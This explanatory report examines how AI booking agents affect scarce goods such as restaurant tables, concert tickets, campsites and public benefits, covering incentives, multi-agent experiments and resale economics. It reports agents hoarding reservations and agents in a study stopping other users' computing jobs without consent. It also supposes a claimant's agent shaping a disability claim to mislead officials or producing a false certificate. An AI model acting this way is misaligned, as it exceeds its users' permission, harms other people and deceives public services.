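A fee for late cancellation only partly deters hoarding. An agent that never forgets a deadline can hold all its tables until just before the fee applies, and it has a reason to, because the user's friends might change their minds again. Under OpenTable's standard rule, the deadline is half an hour before the meal, when a restaurant has little time to find other guests. People who hoard tables but cancel as soon as they have decided do less damage than an agent that waits until the deadline.

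Booking limits help within one site. OpenTable allows one booking per mealtime, but it can't see what the same diner holds elsewhere. *Restaurant Reservations* describes an agent that works across four reservation services and can cancel automatically on three of them. The agent could keep to OpenTable's limit and still hold four tables for the same Friday evening, one on each service.

Agents can also repair some of the damage. If one diner's agent releases a table at half past seven, another diner's agent may notice within seconds and offer it to someone who lives nearby. Before agents, a late cancellation was more likely to leave the table empty. How much this helps depends on how many people are willing to go at such short notice, so it works better in Manhattan than at a campsite three hours' drive from the nearest city.

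An agent that asked before every booking would hoard fewer tables, since its user would know how many they were holding. Meta says Muse asks for approval before it makes a purchase or sends an email, Al Bayan reports. Users who approve every request without reading it would lose most of that protection.

The hoarding argument is based on agents' incentives, and no one has counted how many tables they hold per diner. Hoarding could explain Signorelli's high cancellation rate, but so could agents that misread party sizes or book restaurants their users dislike.

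### Agents on the telephone

Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers its phone himself from 11 each morning. One recent caller sounded very realistic but slightly off, so he asked whether it was a bot. It replied that it was "an AI booking process", according to *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026). Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again, but didn't find this very satisfying because it wouldn't argue back.

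The story appeared in the *Guardian* on 28 November 2026, four days after Meta launched Muse in Britain, and much of the coverage connected the two. But Kowalski (2026), in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*, points out that nobody has confirmed that the caller was Muse. Instinct's agent also makes calls, and anyone can build one that does in ten minutes. Muse can make more calls than most people would to book one dinner, since Kowalski reports that Meta's help page lists a limit of 20 a day.

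Some owners want to rely less on online booking. Strauss told the *Guardian* that he would get rid of it if he could. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, said that impersonal, automated dealings were making him "more analogue" and that diners would find it much easier to get a prime table by ringing. Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to secure tables, called the bots terrifying and warned that restaurants can't tell from an app booking who is coming. Coke has a commercial reason to dislike the bots, because she books by phone and WhatsApp and sells a service that free AI agents could undercut. Owners share her worry about empty tables in December, when restaurants are busiest.

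Moving bookings to the phone takes away an agent's speed advantage. A website can answer thousands of requests a minute, but Strauss can talk to only one caller at a time, so an agent has to wait for the line to clear like everyone else. He can also ask callers how many people are coming and whether they have booked anywhere else. But answering calls takes up his time, and diners who are at work at 11 in the morning lose a convenient way to book.

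Taking bookings by phone doesn't keep agents out, though. Strauss caught this one because its voice was slightly wrong and it told the truth when he asked. If King keeps his best tables for people who ring, diners will have a good reason to have their agents ring too.

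## How can requests that are harmless one by one add up to harm?

Suppose a restaurant releases 100 tables at noon and 1,000 people each want one. Each would value dinner there at $50 more than its price, so the 100 tables are worth a total surplus of $5,000 to diners. If everyone tries by hand and luck decides, each person has a one-in-ten chance of a table and an expected gain of $5, minus the value of the time spent trying.

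Now one diner pays $2 for an AI agent that books faster than any person can. This diner is certain of a table and gains $48. The other 999 compete for the remaining 99 tables, and each one's chance falls from 10% to 9.9%, which none of them would notice.

Other people can buy the same agent. If all 1,000 do, they are equally fast, and each has the same one-in-ten chance of a table as before. But each has now paid $2 for the agent, so their expected gain is $3. Anyone who goes back to trying by hand gets nothing, because the agents take every table first.

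Every diner, including those who dislike agents, has the same reason to use one: they gain more than by trying by hand, however many others have agents. If fewer than 100 others have agents, a diner with an agent gets a table and gains $48, while one who tries by hand gains at most $5. If 100 or more others have agents, a diner who tries by hand gains nothing, while one with an agent still gains at least $3.

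The diners end up worse off if trying by hand used to take them little time. They used to expect $5 minus the value of their time and now expect $3, so they lose if an attempt took less than $2 worth of time and gain if it took more. For people who value their time at $20 an hour, $2 is six minutes. They are all worse off if agents replace 30 seconds of clicking at noon, but better off if agents replace ten minutes of refreshing a page, even though nobody's chance of a table has changed.

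### What happens when more people join

An agent that costs $2 and takes no effort will attract people who would never have sat at a screen at noon to book a table. With 1,000 agents competing, each user's chance of a table is worth $5, and one more agent lowers that by half a cent. The newcomer expects to gain $3 after paying for the agent, and takes about $5 in total from the other thousand users, none of whom loses enough to complain about. The diners as a group are $2 poorer, because they have paid for another agent and the restaurant has no more tables than before.

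People have a reason to keep joining until the expected gain is zero. That happens at 2,500 agents, when the 4% chance of a table is worth $2, the price of an agent. The diners have then spent $5,000 on agents, which is the whole surplus. One hundred of them have a table, and the other 2,400 have each paid $2 without getting one.

| Who tries | Chance of a table | Expected gain each | Total cost of trying |
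|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people by hand, $1 of time each | 10% | $4 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 people by hand, $4 of time each | 10% | $1 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 people with $2 agents | 10% | $3 | $2,000 |
| 2,500 people with $2 agents | 4% | $0 | $5,000 |

Economists studied this problem in physical queues long before AI agents existed, for example in Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). *The Parking Lot Problem* (Arbatskaya, Mukhopadhaya and Rasmusen, 2001) shows that queueing for an underpriced good can consume its entire surplus. It also shows that welfare drops suddenly when supply goes from sufficient to slightly short. If the restaurant had 1,000 tables for its 1,000 diners, nobody would need to hurry. With 999, one person would miss out, so everyone would have a reason to start earlier than the rest, and then earlier still. The paper concludes that when demand is uncertain, supply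 should be well above average demand. A popular restaurant can't do that, but a public office might be able to add appointments.

Cheaper agents save diners money only if the number of diners is limited. At 10 cents each, 50,000 people could join before the expected gain reached zero, and together they would still spend the whole $5,000 surplus. If only 1,000 people want a table, they would spend $100 in all and keep the other $4,900.

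If each of 1,000 agents made 200 requests an hour, the rate that got one Resy user suspended, the restaurant's booking site would have to handle 200,000 requests an hour for 100 tables. The site pays for those requests, so its costs can rise even when the diners are better off.

### Paying for a faster agent

Even without newcomers, diners can use up the surplus by paying for faster agents to beat one another. Suppose a company starts selling a $3 agent that always beats the $2 one. Its first user gains $47. Once all 1,000 diners have it, their chances are back to one in ten and each expects to gain $2. If they all switched to a faster agent at $4, each would expect to gain $1, and at $5 they would expect to gain nothing.

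Stock traders have already been through such a race. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames it on exchanges processing orders one at a time, so that whoever reacts first to a price change takes the profit, even if they are ahead by less than a thousandth of a second. The working-paper version describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by competing although all would be better off if nobody did. The economists find that ordinary investors ultimately pay for the race, because trading becomes more expensive for them. The diners are also in a prisoner's dilemma if trying by hand cost them less than $2 of time.

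A better agent helps its user less as rivals adopt it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured this in a game in which 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Each win added a point and each loss subtracted one. A single agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.11 points more per round than agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage was gone. With six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points less, because they tended to choose the same side and so were often in the majority. Chong and colleagues ran only one to three games for each mixture, all with the same pair of models, so the exact figures may not be reliable. In the race for tables, an agent's advantage also shrinks as others get one, but acting alike never turns it into a disadvantage.

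Some of the money that diners spend on agents goes to developers as profit, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. If an agent costs its developer 10 cents to run and sells for $2, the developer keeps $1.90. The time that people spend refreshing a page, however, is lost. Paid agents could therefore reduce waste even if diners gained nothing from them. They would also give developers a financial stake in the race, much as resale fees give Ticketmaster a stake in scalping.

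### How much depends on the assumptions

The example exaggerates an agent's advantage by letting it win every time against someone who books by hand. But agents don't need to be that good for everyone to want one. An agent that only doubled its user's chances would still be worth $2, whether or not the other 999 diners had agents, and even to someone whose time was worth nothing.

Diners also differ in how much they want the table, which the example leaves out, and the price of an agent keeps some of the less keen away. Someone who would pay only $15 extra for the table wouldn't pay $2 for a one-in-ten chance at it. Tables would then go to people who value them more, which makes up for some of the money spent on agents, though some of those people may simply be richer.

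Diners will stop buying agents when the expected gain reaches zero only if they have a good idea of their chances. People who have never seen how many others are trying could easily overestimate their chances. If everyone believed their chances were twice what they are, 5,000 people would buy agents and spend $10,000 competing for a surplus of $5,000.

In the example, each diner sends one agent after one table, and every table ends up with a guest. Hoarding would do further harm by leaving tables empty.

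### Congestion when searching is cheap

Restaurants can release tables automatically, so an extra request uses little besides computing, but an employer has to read each extra job application. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a chapter on AI agents in markets, uses job applications as its example of congestion. If applying with a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort with AI, employers may receive so many applications that screening costs more and the right candidate is harder to find. Applicants can lose too, because a good application is then more likely to go unread.

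The effort of applying also used to show employers that a candidate was interested, because few people would write a careful letter for a job they didn't want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many online actions work as signals in this way, and that they lose their meaning when agents can perform them in bulk. The same can happen to a restaurant's waiting list. Most people on the list will come when a table opens if joining took some trouble, but if each diner's agent joins twenty lists, the restaurant may have to contact several people before one accepts, while the table stays empty.

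Shahidi and colleagues argue that each person can have good reason to adopt an agent, yet everyone can end up with a poor result. They expect websites to respond by putting a cost back on each request. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge AI agents for visits. The idea is that users should pay for the load their agents impose on others. In the restaurant table example, such a charge would also discourage newcomers and give the site money that diners would otherwise spend on faster agents.

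*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets that run through language models, cites earlier research on platforms that match people with each other. It found that too many applications can destroy much of a platform's value, and that limiting or redirecting them restores it.

Easier search also has large benefits. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare far more options than a person would and to keep looking for longer. A diner's agent might find a good restaurant the diner had never heard of that still has tables on Friday. If enough agents did this, demand would spread out and fewer people would compete for the famous places. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open whether congestion could erase the gains from easier search, and Shahidi and colleagues also treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. The answer depends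 partly on whether agents spread out when they have a choice.

### Agents choosing between two roads

Agents don't always spread out, even when doing so would help them all. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads over 60 rounds. A trip took a little over 20 minutes on a nearly empty road and 100 minutes if every agent chose the same road. An even split gave every agent a 60-minute trip.

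When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, the agents split fairly evenly between the two roads and their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and might switch to that road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Few did, and all ten groups were still jammed after 100 rounds.

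Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the warning and others habitually went against it, which may have kept the roads balanced, whereas the agents behaved much more alike.

In mixed groups, people's journeys got shorter and agents' got longer as the share of agents rose. With five agents among 20 players, both people and agents averaged about 61 minutes. With ten, people averaged 57 and agents about 67. With 15, people had learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. Someone who had delegated the choice would then have spent almost twice as long travelling as someone who hadn't. Unlike in a race for tables, a person without an agent could come out ahead, because choosing quickly gave no advantage and the agents were predictable.

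The warning's effect varied a good deal between models. It added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning and no longer got stuck. But groups of a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. So agents that are newer or reason more can't be relied on to avoid the problem. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

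### Agents competing for limited places

A full restaurant turns people away, unlike a road, which accepts every driver and slows down. In a later experiment that was closer to the restaurant case, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, let agents choose between two computer servers that could each process a limited number of jobs. If too many agents chose one server, a random draw decided whose jobs it accepted.

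In the main test, nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two, so eight of the nine could have succeeded. All nine had evidence that A was working again after a failure. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A. Six succeeded, three failed, and B's two places went unused. If the others had stayed with A, any one of them could have switched to B and been certain of a place, instead of having a two-in-three chance. Agents running on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose B and completed about five jobs on average.

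The agents couldn't see one another's choices and had received identical information, so their reasoning tended to lead them to the same server. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and the Gemini model. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the number and kept choosing A.

No places went to waste when the agents had time for a second attempt, or when only six jobs remained. Restaurant bookings probably work the same way. If a thousand agents all try for the same restaurant three weeks ahead, those that miss out have time to look elsewhere, so other restaurants will still fill. But a table down the street may stay empty if they all try for the same cancelled table an hour before dinner.

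*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for cases in which individually reasonable requests together exceed a shared resource's capacity. More sophisticated agents may make this worse. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Agents that ran on different models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest agents when it could serve fewer than about half of the group, and less often when it could serve more.

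A booking site with 100 tables for 1,000 people has room for far fewer than half of them, but Johnson's result doesn't carry over easily. The simplest agents did well because Johnson had weighted their coin flips so that average demand matched capacity. On the booking site, that would require each agent to hold back nine times out of ten, which no diner's agent would do for the sake of the others. Johnson's game also gave agents a point for holding back whenever too many others went ahead, whereas a fan who stays out of a ticket sale gets nothing. With room for only one agent, the resource in the game was overloaded more than 91% of the time, yet the most successful agents won 84% of their rounds, mostly by staying out.

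Johnson used language models that are tiny by current standards. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tried a similar game with commercial models in groups of three or four. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. If the agents had decided by suitably weighted coin flips, they would have overloaded it in roughly 26% to 31% of rounds. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap between them.

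### One agent each, or one for everyone

In all of these games, the agents had to choose without talking to one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether communication would help. In 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, either each user had a separate agent or a single agent served every user. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings, even when the separate agents could send messages.

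In one setting, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic over the course of a morning. To fit one in, an agent had to reschedule someone's routine appointment. When patients gave their details over several calls, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 managed this for 70% of urgent patients, compared with 85% for a single agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents managed it for 57% and a single agent for 93%.

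The separate agents often failed because they weren't pushy enough. Many running on Claude Sonnet 5 offered urgent patients a place on a waiting list or self-care advice, and many running on Claude Opus 5 booked a later day rather than move a routine appointment. With clearer instructions, which included not accepting any substitute for a same-day visit, the Opus agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. The single agent succeeded 84% of the time, but it didn't have the new instructions. Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from how the agents understood their task.

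In another setting, groups of four to 16 users shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents, which frequently completed the order before reading the message about it. The researchers reran failed attempts with Claude Opus 5, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. The group honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with about 46% of reruns without the block.

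When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, those running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total, so the group gained while the users whose jobs were stopped or cut back lost out.

*Worse Together* deals with users whose wishes mostly allowed for a compromise. Compromise is harder when a thousand strangers want the same 100 tables, because 900 of them will go without no matter who does the booking. A single agent acting for all of them could still help by picking 100 people at random and booking their tables once. Everyone would have the same one-in-ten chance without a race, and diners would keep nearly all of the $5,000 surplus. Rival companies' agents have no such arrangement, and if they did, each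 user would have a reason to leave it and send a faster agent.

### How much do these games say about booking and ticket sales?

The road and server games apply best when people have several acceptable options. A user who asks for "somewhere good on Friday" leaves the choice of restaurant to the agent. If thousands of users give the same instruction to agents built on a few similar models, many agents may choose the same restaurant and compete for its tables. Differences between users should reduce this crowding, because real diners live in different places and like different food, while the agents in the server game had identical information.

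Unlike drivers in the road game, fans who want tickets to a particular concert have no alternative to switch to. A hall with 1,000 seats sells 1,000 tickets whether 5,000 agents try or 500,000, so no seats go to waste even if the agents all think alike. The losses come from what people spend on trying and from the traffic that the site has to handle. The table example describes these losses better than the road game does.

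Both kinds of game probably understate how aggressively agents would send requests during a ticket sale. Agents in Johnson's game scored points for holding back, and drivers on a crowded road had an alternative, but a fan's agent has no such reward or alternative. If one agent stops sending requests when the ticket site is close to crashing, it will not save the site and will probably lose its place.

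Repetition also gives people a chance to learn how agents behave. The people in the mixed road groups learned over 40 rounds which road the agents avoided. A restaurant that releases tables every morning gives diners a similar chance, but a band may come to town only once in five years, which is too rarely for fans to learn this way.

None of these experiments had agents race for places that went to the fastest, with users who could pay for more speed. The table example is therefore still only reasoning about incentives, and it depends heavily on what each attempt costs and how many people join in. A booking platform could measure part of this by comparing the number of requests per booked table before and after its customers began using agents. If that number rose tenfold while the restaurants filled no more tables, most of the extra effort would have gone into competing for the same tables.

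## Who gains and who loses when agents compete for scarce goods?

Competition between agents affects who gets tables, tickets and campsites, and how much effort people waste trying to get them. Economists and fans have long argued over the same effects in ticket resale, which many economists think does some good.

Take an $80 concert ticket that would resell for $200. A student would pay at most $120 to see the show, and a lawyer would pay at most $250. If the student gets the ticket and goes, the student is $40 better off and the lawyer gains nothing. Both do better if the student sells the ticket to the lawyer for $200. But if a broker gets the ticket first, the lawyer pays the same $200 and the student gains nothing.

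| What happens | Student gains | Lawyer gains | Broker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student goes to the show | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Student sells to the lawyer | $120 | $50 | $0 |
| Broker sells to the lawyer | $0 | $50 | $120, minus costs |

The total gain is $170 whether the student or the broker sells, apart from what the broker spends on software and accounts. Measuring only the total would therefore show little difference between the two sales, though the difference is large for the student.

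### The case for resale and paid help

Resale lets people change their plans. In a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, Moss argues that it is the only way for fans to get their money back when they fall ill or have to work (*State Regulation of the Resale Ticket Market*, 2026). Buyers can also find bargains when a show is less popular than expected. *Why the concert ticket resale market benefits everyone* (World Economic Forum, 2015) describes a comparison of concert prices before and after Craigslist, a classified advertising site, arrived in a city. Prices rose for shows that were likely to sell out and fell for the others.

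Resale also helps people who can't be at a screen when tickets go on sale. A surgeon who is operating when a sale opens at noon can buy from a reseller that evening, or pay an assistant to try for tickets at noon. An AI agent offers the same help for less money.

In its poll *Ticket Resale*, the Kent Clark Center asked economists whether laws limiting resale leave potential audiences worse off on average. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford called such laws a classic example of keeping tickets from the people who value them most. Katherine Baicker of the University of Chicago agreed that audiences are worse off in the aggregate, but added that this might not be true for most people. Janet Currie of Princeton expected scalpers to buy up the tickets if nothing stopped them, so that "High income people gain, but low income people lose."

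### How large is the gain from resale?

Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated that ticket resale for major rock concerts increased allocative efficiency by 5% on average, which roughly means that the people in the seats were willing to pay 5% more in total to be there. But resale also led fans and brokers to try harder to get underpriced tickets, and this extra effort and the transaction costs of resale cancelled a third of the gain, leaving a little over 3%.

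An earlier draft, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2010), matched Ticketmaster's records for 56 concerts in the summer of 2004, by acts such as Madonna and Prince, with resales on eBay and StubHub. On those sites, fans and brokers resold about 5% of the roughly one million tickets at an average mark-up of 41%, although about a quarter of the resold tickets went for less than the original price. Fans made 46% of the resales.

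Nobody can directly observe what a seat is worth to the person sitting in it, so the economists inferred it from how quickly tickets sold and their resale prices. In their model, people first choose how hard to try to be early, then decide whether to buy, and finally trade. The economists then ran the model without resale and compared the results.

The draft put the gain at 1%, with 60% of it lost to extra effort and trading costs. The change from 1% to 5% between versions suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the model's design. In both versions, resale produces a small net benefit on average, but in the draft some concerts would have produced more total benefit without it.

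The draft also estimates that resale at its actual level left concertgoers about 1% worse off. In a simulation where trading was free and easy, the total value of the seats to the people in them rose by almost 12%, but concertgoers were 17% worse off because they paid so much more. Resellers, including fans who sold their own tickets, gained more than the total increase in value.

AI agents could bring the market closer to the one in that simulation. The draft estimates that reselling a ticket cost an ordinary fan the equivalent of $61, partly because many people had never sold anything on eBay. An agent that lists the ticket and deals with buyers could remove most of that cost. More fans would then sell, and more people would buy tickets only to resell them.

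Agents could also make resale more useful to concertgoers. In the 2004 data, the keenest fans tended to try hardest and so got to the front of the queue. If everyone's agent is equally fast, keen fans lose that advantage and the order becomes close to random. When the draft simulated a random order without resale, the people who got seats valued them 31.5% less in total than when fans chose how hard to try. Allowing resale corrected so much of this mismatch that concertgoers gained as well. The simulations use concerts from 2004, when fans had no agents, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

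### The $11 billion estimate

Shearer (2026) is much more critical of resale. The paper, *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group. It estimates how much resale and service charges add to the cost of live events in the United States each year.

Shearer's $11.3 billion estimate combines resale markups and service fees. Some buyers pay a total of $4.9 billion above the original price of tickets. Shearer subtracts the $414 million that other buyers save when tickets resell for less, which leaves about $4.5 billion. Ticketing platforms also collect $13.6 billion in service fees, and Shearer considers half of that, $6.8 billion, excessive.

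About 60% of the total therefore comes from fees, which fans pay even when they buy from the official seller. INTIX's *Ticket Resellers are Inflating the Cost of Live Music and Sports* (2026), an announcement of the paper, attributes the whole $11 billion to resellers in its headline. Stopping every scalper would remove at most the $4.5 billion and the fees on those resales.

What counts as an excessive fee is partly a matter of judgment. Shearer wants to cap fees at 10% of ticket prices. If fees averaged 20%, that cap would remove half of them, in line with the estimate. A 15% cap would remove only a quarter, or $3.4 billion. Actual fees may be higher than 20%. The US Government Accountability Office's *Event Ticket Sales* (2018) found average fees of 27% on first sales and 31% on resales, though its sample was not representative of all events.

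The $414 million in savings matches a figure from Protect Ticket Rights, which Ticket News describes as a consumer advocacy group. Hypebot, a music industry news site, reports that the group is an arm of the National Association of Ticket Brokers. Brokers had no reason to understate the savings, yet buyers still paid about $12 in mark-ups for every dollar saved. Hypebot's *Vanderbilt Study* reports that two trade groups for venues and performers' representatives have endorsed Shearer's paper. These groups also have an interest in the outcome, because their members want the money to go to venues and artists.

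Shearer's estimate is compatible with Leslie and Sorensen's because they measure different things. When a fan pays a broker $120 above the original price, Shearer counts a $120 loss to the audience. Leslie and Sorensen also count the broker's gain, so the payment cancels out. Their total depends only on how much resale improves the match between fans and seats, minus wasted effort and trading costs. Resale could therefore raise total welfare by a few per cent while costing audiences billions of dollars.

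Audiences would save the full $4.5 billion only if sellers kept their own prices unchanged after the brokers left. Moss expects resale limits to hurt fans, because without a working resale market they could buy only from Ticketmaster and pay its fees. Shearer's proposed cap on fees partly answers that objection.

### How Shearer answers the economists

Shearer would still let people resell tickets for up to the original price, so a fan who falls ill could recover the cost. That answers most of Moss's point about changed plans, which supports allowing resale but not mark-ups. But agents will still watch for returned tickets and compete to buy them, because a ticket that costs $80 and would fetch $200 is underpriced.

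Shearer also argues that high resale prices don't encourage supply the way high prices usually do, because the extra money goes to brokers instead of the artists and venues that could put on more shows. This is mostly right, though a band can still infer from high resale prices that a second night would sell. In Leslie and Sorensen's draft, easier resale also raised the original sellers' revenue on average, since people are more willing to buy a ticket they can resell.

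Shearer adds that brokers override the prices artists chose and add their own fees, overheads and profits. Leslie and Sorensen already subtract trading costs in their estimate and still find a small gain. But their method measures how much people value a ticket by what they would pay for it, so it can't be used to answer an artist who wanted poorer fans to be able to come.

### Is a queue fairer than a price?

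In the example, the lawyer would pay more than twice as much as the student, but that doesn't mean the lawyer wants to see the show twice as much. The student may have only $120 to spare this month, while the lawyer may spend $250 on an ordinary night out. Shearer likewise argues that resellers often move tickets to wealthier fans rather than to those who value them most.

The philosopher Michael Sandel develops this argument in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). People in a queue give up time instead of money, and everyone has the same 24 hours in a day. Sandel also thinks that selling some things treats them in the wrong way. He gives the example of a campsite in Yosemite National Park, which is meant to be open to people whatever their income.

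The data in Leslie and Sorensen's draft can't be used to measure how often resale takes a seat from a keen fan with little money and gives it to a richer, less interested one. They cover prices, seats and dates of sale, but not buyers' incomes.

The usual reply is that queues aren't equal either. A student may be free at noon when a nurse is on shift, and fast internet helps, as Wind noted. Experience helps too. According to the draft, buying on the first day of a sale cost a typical fan the equivalent of about $24 in effort, while brokers could buy early at about a sixth of an ordinary buyer's cost. Professionals therefore already had a large advantage in the queue for concert tickets in 2004, even though Sandel defends queues on grounds of equality.

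Which method is fairer depends on the good and on who wants it. For dinner at a fashionable restaurant, it may not matter much if richer people get more of the tables. For a child's swimming lessons or an appointment at a public office, need matters more, and neither money nor speed measures it.

### Could agents make access more equal?

The rich have long been able to pay someone to wait in line for them. If a cheap agent can do the same job, a nurse can compete for a campsite while at work, and so can someone who is busy caring for a small child. A person whose disability slows their use of a booking page no longer has to complete it faster than everyone else. For these users, an agent removes a disadvantage unrelated to how much they wanted or needed the campsite.

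Pattison and colleagues point out that agents could also help ordinary users compare prices, negotiate terms and challenge unfair charges. Much of this help needn't harm other customers, since one person can contest a wrong bill without raising anyone else's. But when the number of campsites is fixed, helping nurses get more of them leaves fewer for other people, which is an improvement only if the old division was unfair.

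People also won't all have the same help. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. It also draws on older research about the digital divide to point out that being allowed to use a technology doesn't mean being able to use it well. Someone whose free chatbot can only advise them to check for cancellations is at a disadvantage against someone whose agent watches the site and books for them.

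As in stock trading, an agent with a tiny but reliable lead in speed can win nearly every race for a restaurant table. The strongest language model won't necessarily have that lead, because a simple script can refresh a page and a more expensive model won't make the restaurant's site respond faster. Users who spend more are more likely to gain an advantage from more frequent checks, a better connection or extra accounts. A stronger model should help more when the task involves judgment, such as persuading a restaurant manager to find a table or noticing that a nearby campsite would do just as well. Limits on requests and accounts would therefore reduce some of the advantages of paying more, but not all of them.

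### Being without an agent

Isaacs reports Wind's warning that using an agent could become "almost a requirement for participation". In the earlier example with 100 restaurant tables, someone without an agent had no chance of getting a table once enough others had agents. People who don't have a payment card or don't want to give software their passwords could be left out, even if they aren't poor.

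Wind is also concerned about local access, because agents can find cheap campgrounds and recreation programmes for people anywhere in the world. Imagine that 200 local families want 50 campsites and face no outside competition, mainly because outsiders don't know the campground exists. Each family has a one-in-four chance. If agents bring in 10,000 outsiders and everyone is equally fast, that chance falls to about one in 200.

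Wind adds that outside demand could raise prices, encourage speculation and strain local infrastructure, as short-term rentals have done in housing. But some of the outsiders may be city families with little money who had never heard of the campground. The case for favouring local people is also weaker at a park that taxpayers across the country pay for than at a town swimming pool. Wind suggests reserving a share of places for local people and keeping the rest open to everyone.

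### What data would settle the question?

There don't seem to be any published figures on who uses booking agents by income or disability, so we can't tell whether agents mostly help people whom the old queues shut out or people who were already doing well.

Park authorities could start with their own booking records, which usually include campers' home addresses. If the share of bookings from nearby or poorer areas fell as agents spread, and fell less at campgrounds that use a lottery, that would support Wind's concern. Booking records leave out people who tried to book and failed, so the authorities would also need to survey those who wanted a place. The survey could ask about working hours, disability, and whether people had used an agent and paid for it.

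A platform that admits agents through an approved channel could compare how often free and paid agents succeed when they try to book the same restaurant tables. If both succeed equally often, paying more gives users little advantage. If paid agents get most of the tables, giving everyone a basic agent won't make access equal.

An experiment would give better evidence than either comparison. A city could offer free booking agents to families near randomly chosen swimming pools and see who gets lessons. It would have to vary the share of families with agents from pool to pool. Giving agents to ten families at a pool would show how much an agent helps when few others have one, but not who gets lessons when every family has one.

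The debate over ticket resale lacks data on who ends up in the seats. Researchers could survey audiences on the same tour in places with and without limits on resale prices, asking about income, how long people had followed the artist and how they got their tickets. If resale mainly brought in richer people who cared less about the artist, Shearer's objection would be much stronger. The economists would have the better case if it mainly brought in devoted fans who had been at work when the tickets went on sale.

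## What happens when agents make benefits and appeals easy to claim?

A public benefit, unlike a restaurant table, is owed to everyone who qualifies, so one more eligible claim for housing support doesn't push anyone else out of the queue. But officials have to read each claim and a budget has to cover it, so a large number of valid claims can still strain the service.

An agent can make it very cheap to claim a benefit or file an appeal. Council tax bands determine how much local tax a British household pays, and a columnist in Computer Weekly put the cost of using an agent to appeal against one at "one click and about 12p". At that price, an appeal is worth making even if it will probably fail.

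The phrase "gaming the system" covers very different conduct, and people sometimes apply it to claimants who use agents to get what they are owed. For example, a man with a low income may qualify for a rent subsidy he has never heard of, and his agent may find it and fill in the form.

Suppose he also applies for a disability benefit, and the form asks how far he can walk. He manages 50 metres on a bad day and 500 on a good one. The agent has read the assessment criteria and shapes the claim to fit them by suggesting he describe a bad day. His answer is true, but an official may think he is less mobile than he is. If he can walk as far as he likes and his agent produces a medical certificate that says he can't, he is committing fraud.

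Shaping is the hardest of these to judge. Welfare advisers have long told clients to describe their bad days, often because people play down their difficulties. The advice can make a claim more accurate, but it makes the claim misleading if the man has few bad days.

### Do hurdles keep out the right people?

Agents could reduce the learning, paperwork and stress that make up administrative burden. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) points out that agents could explain the rules in plain language, complete the forms and chase an office that doesn't reply.

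In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that such hurdles can help a government that can't observe need directly. Suppose a benefit worth $100 requires five hours of queueing. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $150, so they stay away, while someone who could earn $10 an hour would give up only $50, so they still claim. The queue wastes the poorer person's time, but the government saves money that it can use to pay poorer people more.

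A hurdle helps direct benefits to needy people only if it is easier for them to clear than for others. Paperwork often screens out needy people instead, because it is hardest for people who are ill or read poorly. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients nearby fell by 16%, and the effect was largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions.

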